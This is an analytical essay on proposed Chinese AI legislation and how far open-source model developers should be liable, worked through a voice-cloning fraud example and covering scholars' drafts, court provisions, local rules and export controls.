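Suppose a laboratory releases a large speech model that counts as a foundation model, and a company uses it to build a paid voice-cloning service. One of the company's customers imitates a man's voice, calls his mother and persuades her to transfer 200,000 yuan (about US$28,000). A bank had warned both the company and the laboratory that this customer was using the service for scams, but neither did anything.

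The customer owes the mother the full 200,000 yuan regardless of how the laboratory released its model. The company is jointly and severally liable for the same amount under Article 87 because it knew about the fraud and failed to act. If the company is insured, Article 91 lets the mother claim directly from the insurer. She can recover her loss only once, although Article 89 allows punitive damages in serious cases if a wrongdoer knew of a significant safety risk and ignored it.

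The laboratory's position depends on how it released the model:

| Release | Scholars' Draft | Model AI Law 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Up to 200,000 yuan, jointly with the others | Up to 200,000 yuan |
| Open but paid for | No joint liability under Article 90, but possibly up to 200,000 yuan under Article 85 | Up to 200,000 yuan |
| Free and open | Nothing under the draft, but a Civil Code claim is possible | Up to 200,000 yuan, which a court may reduce or waive |

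**If the model is closed,** Article 90 makes the laboratory jointly liable because it could have acted on the warning, for instance by cutting off the company's access. The mother could collect the whole sum from the laboratory if the customer had disappeared and the company was bankrupt. The laboratory would not be liable under this article without the warning or some other reason why it should have known.

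**If the model is open but paid for,** Article 90 no longer makes the laboratory jointly liable. The mother could still rely on Article 85. If the model were critical AI, the laboratory would have to prove that it was not at fault, which would be hard because it had ignored a warning. But she would need to persuade the court that the model caused her loss, and the laboratory would blame the customer and the company. It could also argue that Article 90 should prevail because it is the more specific rule. The draft does not explain how to divide the loss, so the laboratory might owe all of it, part of it or nothing.

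**If the model is free and open,** Article 95 removes both claims. The mother could still sue the laboratory under the Civil Code, but she would have to prove fault herself. Article 1169 of the Code makes anyone who helps another person commit a tort jointly and severally liable, so in theory she could recover 200,000 yuan. Publishing a general speech model is hard to call help with a particular fraud, though the ignored warning would strengthen her case. A laboratory that charged for its open model might have a better defence to this claim, because it could cite Article 90 as evidence that lawmakers had rejected joint liability for open-source models. A laboratory outside the law could not rely on that article directly.

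The results under the Model AI Law assume that version 2.0 kept version 1.0's presumption of fault, that the laboratory breached a duty, and that the court holds it responsible for the loss. Because its release was free and open, the laboratory could then ask for relief if it met the compliance and safety conditions. If it had investigated the warning and published a tool for detecting cloned voices, the court might reduce its share to 50,000 yuan or to nothing. If it had ignored the warning, it would probably get no reduction and could owe the full 200,000 yuan.

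## How the proposals were received and what lawmakers have done since

Lawmakers have adopted neither draft's exemption. In September 2026, however, the Supreme People's Court told judges they may release some free open-source developers from liability, on terms similar to those in part of the Model AI Law. By then, Chinese open-weight models had spread around the world, and scholars disagreed more about whether China needed a single AI law than about whether to protect open source.

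### The 2024 symposium

In May 2024, Beihang University's social science journal published a symposium by Yang and colleagues on whether an AI law was necessary and feasible. The eight contributors included Zhou Hui, who led the Model AI Law, and six of the seven people who wrote the Scholars' Draft. None of them opposed an AI law, so the symposium is poor evidence of what the wider profession thought. They disagreed about what the law should look like.

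Zhang Linghan wanted regulators to sort AI into grades, update the grades as the technology changed, and reserve the heaviest duties for critical AI. Zhou's team distrusted grading because vague criteria would leave companies unsure of their duties and raise their costs. The team preferred a negative list, which a company could check in advance to see whether it needed a permit. Regulators could revise either system after a model's release, which would be difficult for a developer who cannot recall the weights.

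The contributors also disagreed about emphasis and detail. Yang Jianjun wanted safety to be a stated purpose and basic principle of the law. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue replied, in effect, that the law's first aim should be innovation, which they thought scholars often neglected. Zheng Zhifeng and Cheng Ying favoured broad provisions that left matters such as self-driving cars to later legislation.

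The essays did not disagree in this way about open source. Zhang, Zhou Hui, Cheng and Han Xuzhi all recommended some form of relief, and the other essays did not discuss it. Cheng also proposed simpler filing and other exemptions for small companies, writing that many of them knew little about the existing rules and that identical duties for everyone could give large competitors an advantage. A rule based on size would help a start-up with a closed model but not a large company that publishes its weights. It would address the concern about unpaid or poorly resourced developers more directly than a rule based on openness.

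### Open-weight models after DeepSeek

In January 2025, less than a year after the Scholars' Draft appeared, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its open model DeepSeek-R1. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), writing in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, credited the model with lowering costs and improving performance, and called it an important sign that China could overcome foreign technology restrictions. They thought newer companies such as DeepSeek had set a de facto standard for Chinese models. They urged the government to regulate open source fairly lightly, but did not recommend an exemption from liability.

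Two of the weaknesses they described are relevant to the drafts. Open models lacked a lasting source of profit, so some developers would struggle to pay damages. Developers in China and abroad also rarely published their training data, because they wanted to avoid disputes. A law that required open data would therefore exclude most of the models that had made open source important.

The government has since promoted open release as part of its foreign policy. The People's Daily article *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (August 2026) cited the open release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 while presenting AI as a public good. The World Internet Conference, which opened in Wuzhen on 3 November, made open source part of its official theme, according to Science and Technology Daily.

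This made both granting and refusing an exemption riskier. Heavy liability could now slow an industry that the government presents as a national success. But an exemption for all free open-source AI would cover some of China's leading commercial models, and the more products companies build on those models, the more people a flaw in one of them can hurt.

### The *Science* article

In October 2025 Zhu Yue, an assistant professor at Tongji University, and colleagues presented open-source exemptions as a strength of China's approach in a Policy Forum article in *Science*. According to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), they described a system with six pillars and concluded that it had notably encouraged open-source innovation while keeping safety risks under control. Version 3.0 of the Model AI Law lists Zhu among its authors, and Zhou Hui and Zhang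 Linghan co-wrote the article. The assessment therefore comes partly from people who had proposed such exemptions.

Xinhua's main example concerns rules already in force. A developer can put a model on GitHub or Hugging Face, two websites for sharing code and models, without filing it with regulators. That fits the Interim Measures, but not because the model is open. A company that develops a closed model and never offers it to the public does not have to file it either.

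In October 2025, the exemptions from compensation described in the previous two sections existed only in the scholars' drafts. A foreign reader told that China had "open-source exemptions" could easily think its legislature had already enacted them.

The claim about results is harder to judge. Chinese companies published many models under the existing rules, but they also had commercial reasons to do so, such as winning users abroad, so it is unclear from their releases how much the filing rule contributed.

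### Doubts about a single AI law

Yao Xu, of the Fudan Development Institute in Shanghai, argued against a comprehensive AI law in *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach*, an interview published by Southern People Weekly in May 2026. Yao said AI changes too fast for such a law to keep up. The EU legislated early, Yao said, and now has trouble applying its rules for high-risk systems and will find them hard to change. Yao would grade AI by risk, as the EU does, but would rather adjust China's existing rules in small, quick steps. One candidate for adjustment is the filing system, through which nearly 800 models had passed.

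Yao sympathizes with open-source developers. Anyone can download their models, so Yao doubts that later problems can easily be traced back to the developers. Yao also said that no country makes foundation-model developers bear unlimited joint and several liability, and that most liability falls on whoever builds the product. Yao thinks the safety valves that many people want developers to put into open models would be difficult both technically and as policy.

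The difficulty of tracing harm is a weaker argument for an exemption than it seems. If the patient in the earlier example cannot trace her injury to the medical model's developer, she loses under the ordinary fault rule anyway. An exemption changes the result only when she can trace it, perhaps because the clinic used the model unaltered and the developer's tests had revealed the dangerous dose.

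Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same CASS law institute as Zhou Hui, is more patient about legislation. In a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi supported making rules for particular sectors first and a unified law once conditions were ready. Lawmakers would need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how existing regulation works in practice. They could learn some of this from court cases and local legislation. But Zhi wanted the boundaries of liability between developers, providers and users settled within three to five years.

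Sun Xiaoxia (2026), a law professor at Zhejiang University, objected more to the motive for legislating than to legislation itself. Writing in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, Sun warned against a law driven by "risk anxiety" and proposed matching an AI system's abilities and judgement to the task it performs. In October 2026 the institute Sun directs and three other bodies published another expert draft of an AI law. Scholars told Caixin, in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026), that the draft responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and the burden on small firms.

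### Calls for heavier developer liability

Some Chinese lawyers want developers to carry more responsibility. In Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) ("How Should Legislation Solve the Problems of AI Governance?"), Li Shiliang, a deputy to the National People's Congress and head of the Sichuan lawyers' association, said tougher liability for AI developers and controllers was a practical necessity. Pan Jingui, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, criticised the defence that technology is neutral. Pan argued that developers play a substantial part in creating the content because they choose the training data, design the model and filter its output, so they should not automatically receive safe-harbour protection.

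Li and Pan discussed AI in general, and neither proposed special duties for open models. Much of Pan's argument would still apply to open-weight developers, who choose the data and design just as developers of closed models do. Pan's point about filtering would not apply, because developers cannot filter what a copy of their model produces on someone else's computer.

The lawyer Zeng Lin suggested a more discriminating test to the same newspaper, based on who controls the technology, who profits from it, and who can foresee the infringement. A student who posts a free model would usually have a good defence under this test. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid service would have a much weaker defence on the question of profit, even if it had no control over the use that caused the harm.

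### The official plans since 2025

The government has committed more firmly to an AI law but has said almost nothing publicly about what it will contain. In its 2025 plan, the State Council promised only to promote legislative work for AI development. In its 2026 plan, published on 11 May, it promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. Phoebe Zhang reported in *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean* that this was China's first confirmation that it was drawing up a comprehensive law.

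The 2026 plan of the legislature's Standing Committee, approved in December 2025 and revised in April 2026, schedules 15 bills for further review and 19 for first review, but no AI law. It lists AI among the preparatory projects, for which the responsible bodies should press ahead with research and drafting. The committee would review the results "as circumstances allow".

Officials therefore have instructions to draft legislation, but a complete text may not exist, and the government does not appear to have published one. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the commission would accelerate "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin (2026),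 reporting on the press conference, noted that China still had no national statute devoted to AI.

Neither these plans nor Wang's reported remarks mention an exemption for open source. The phrase "healthy development" would fit a law with or without one.

The slow pace has precedents. A contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* observes that the Chinese state often puts off sweeping intervention until problems become visible, systematic and politically important. The contributor credits this tolerance with helping the early internet economy but warns that sharp reversals can frighten investors and entrepreneurs. Open-source developers have also benefited from this tolerance and would be exposed to a similar reversal.

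A growing number of court disputes had also strengthened demands for a comprehensive legal framework, Phoebe Zhang reported in June 2026 in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls*. Three months later, the Supreme People's Court acted without waiting for that framework.

### The Supreme People's Court adopts a form of relief

The court's September provisions also contain a passage on open source that Zhao's account of them does not mention. The lawyer You Yunting (2026) quotes it in an article for the Chinese news site Huxiu. It gives judges two instructions:

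- In cases about open-source software, they should consider the type of licence, the restrictions it imposes, the safety and compliance measures taken, and how much the developer or provider disclosed. They should then grant "appropriate" relief from liability.
- If someone gives away open-source code modules needed to develop AI software and publicly explains what they do and what safety risks they carry, a court may find that person not liable in tort for harm caused by others' use of the modules.

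Article 83 of the Model AI Law makes the same distinction, with nearly the same condition about disclosure. The resemblance alone does not show that the court borrowed from the draft. The court's version is weaker because it leaves the decision on code modules to the judge and covers only tort claims, so a regulator could still impose a fine.

Judges can also use the provisions to help decide whether a developer was at fault, and a developer who clearly warned people about a risk has a stronger case that it acted carefully.

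Shen Weixing, who directs Tsinghua University's institute for intelligent rule of law, defended the relief in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV (2026), giving much the same reasons as Han Xuzhi had for the Scholars' Draft. Shen added that the biggest worry in drafting the provisions was that new rules might hold back technology and industry.

The passage could affect the mother in the voice-cloning example. If its model was free and open, the laboratory could cite the court's provisions against her Civil Code claim. It would first have to persuade the judge that a whole speech model is a "code module", which seems doubtful. Otherwise it would have to rely on the broader instruction, under which its safety measures matter. The laboratory ignored the bank's warning, so it would be in a poor position to ask for relief.

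You doubts that the best-known Chinese models would qualify in any case. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have short licences that disclaim warranties and responsibility but do not explain the models' functions or risks. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B uses the longer Apache 2.0 licence, which You considers somewhat better but still a conventional disclaimer. You recommends that developers describe a model's purpose, technical limits and possible harms, list prohibited uses, and give people a way to report flaws. In You's view, developers keep their licences simple partly so that other companies' lawyers will approve the models quickly.

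That criticism may be too strict. Under the quoted passage, developers would have to explain functions and risks publicly, but not necessarily in the licence. A technical report or the model's download page might be enough if it discussed the relevant danger.

Adding a list of prohibited uses could create a different problem, because under the usual definition an open-source licence may not forbid particular fields of use. If a developer banned medical use to impress a court, the other side might argue that the model was no longer open source. A plain warning that the model gives unreliable medical advice would avoid this. A student could also write one with very little effort, unlike the compliance framework in Article 83.

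### Local rules, safety guidance and export controls

Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, has gone furthest in writing separate rules for open source. In August 2026 the city published a draft regulation for consultation. Huang (2026), in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节*, described it as the first in China with a separate chapter on open source. The draft covers communities, foundations, licences and compliance certification. It also proposes relief from liability for open-source data and a graded system for assessing open-source safety.

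Liability relief for data is narrower than relief for models, and a city cannot cancel duties under the Civil Code. Hangzhou's rules could still influence national policy if they work. The state magazine Liaowang, in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), presented local AI legislation as a way to explore approaches to future safety rules.

Meanwhile, the risks of openness have received more attention in national safety guidance. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration, one for technical standards and the other for computer emergencies, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, and attribute the new attention to the rapid spread of models from Chinese developers.

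The framework identifies two main dangers. A flaw in an open foundation model can pass into every product built on it, and criminals can use open models to train malicious ones. The proposed remedy is only to better assess how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it does little to stop a criminal from retraining a model that had no flaw for malicious use.

The framework is not binding, so it creates no new liability for developers. But Sheehan and Singer expect parts of it to become technical standards quickly. Ten days after its release, the standards body invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The framework grades AI by level of intelligence, application and scale of use. Openness is not a factor, so a powerful and popular open model could receive a high grade despite being free. Such standards could also matter in court, where judges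 must now consider a developer's safety measures.

Other officials want stronger controls on AI generally. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Such a system would not have to target open models, but it would be hard to reconcile with the Scholars' Draft, which would exempt even the most powerful free models from the law.

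The draft export controls of October 2026 come closer to the Model AI Law's approach of lighter treatment within the rules. They would simplify licensing for open-source exports, not remove it. A developer whose unreleased model contained restricted technology therefore could not rely on the exemption for public technology when first releasing it abroad. The government would decide whether to allow the release before publication, while it could still stop the weights from spreading. The controls would not cover who must compensate a victim afterwards.
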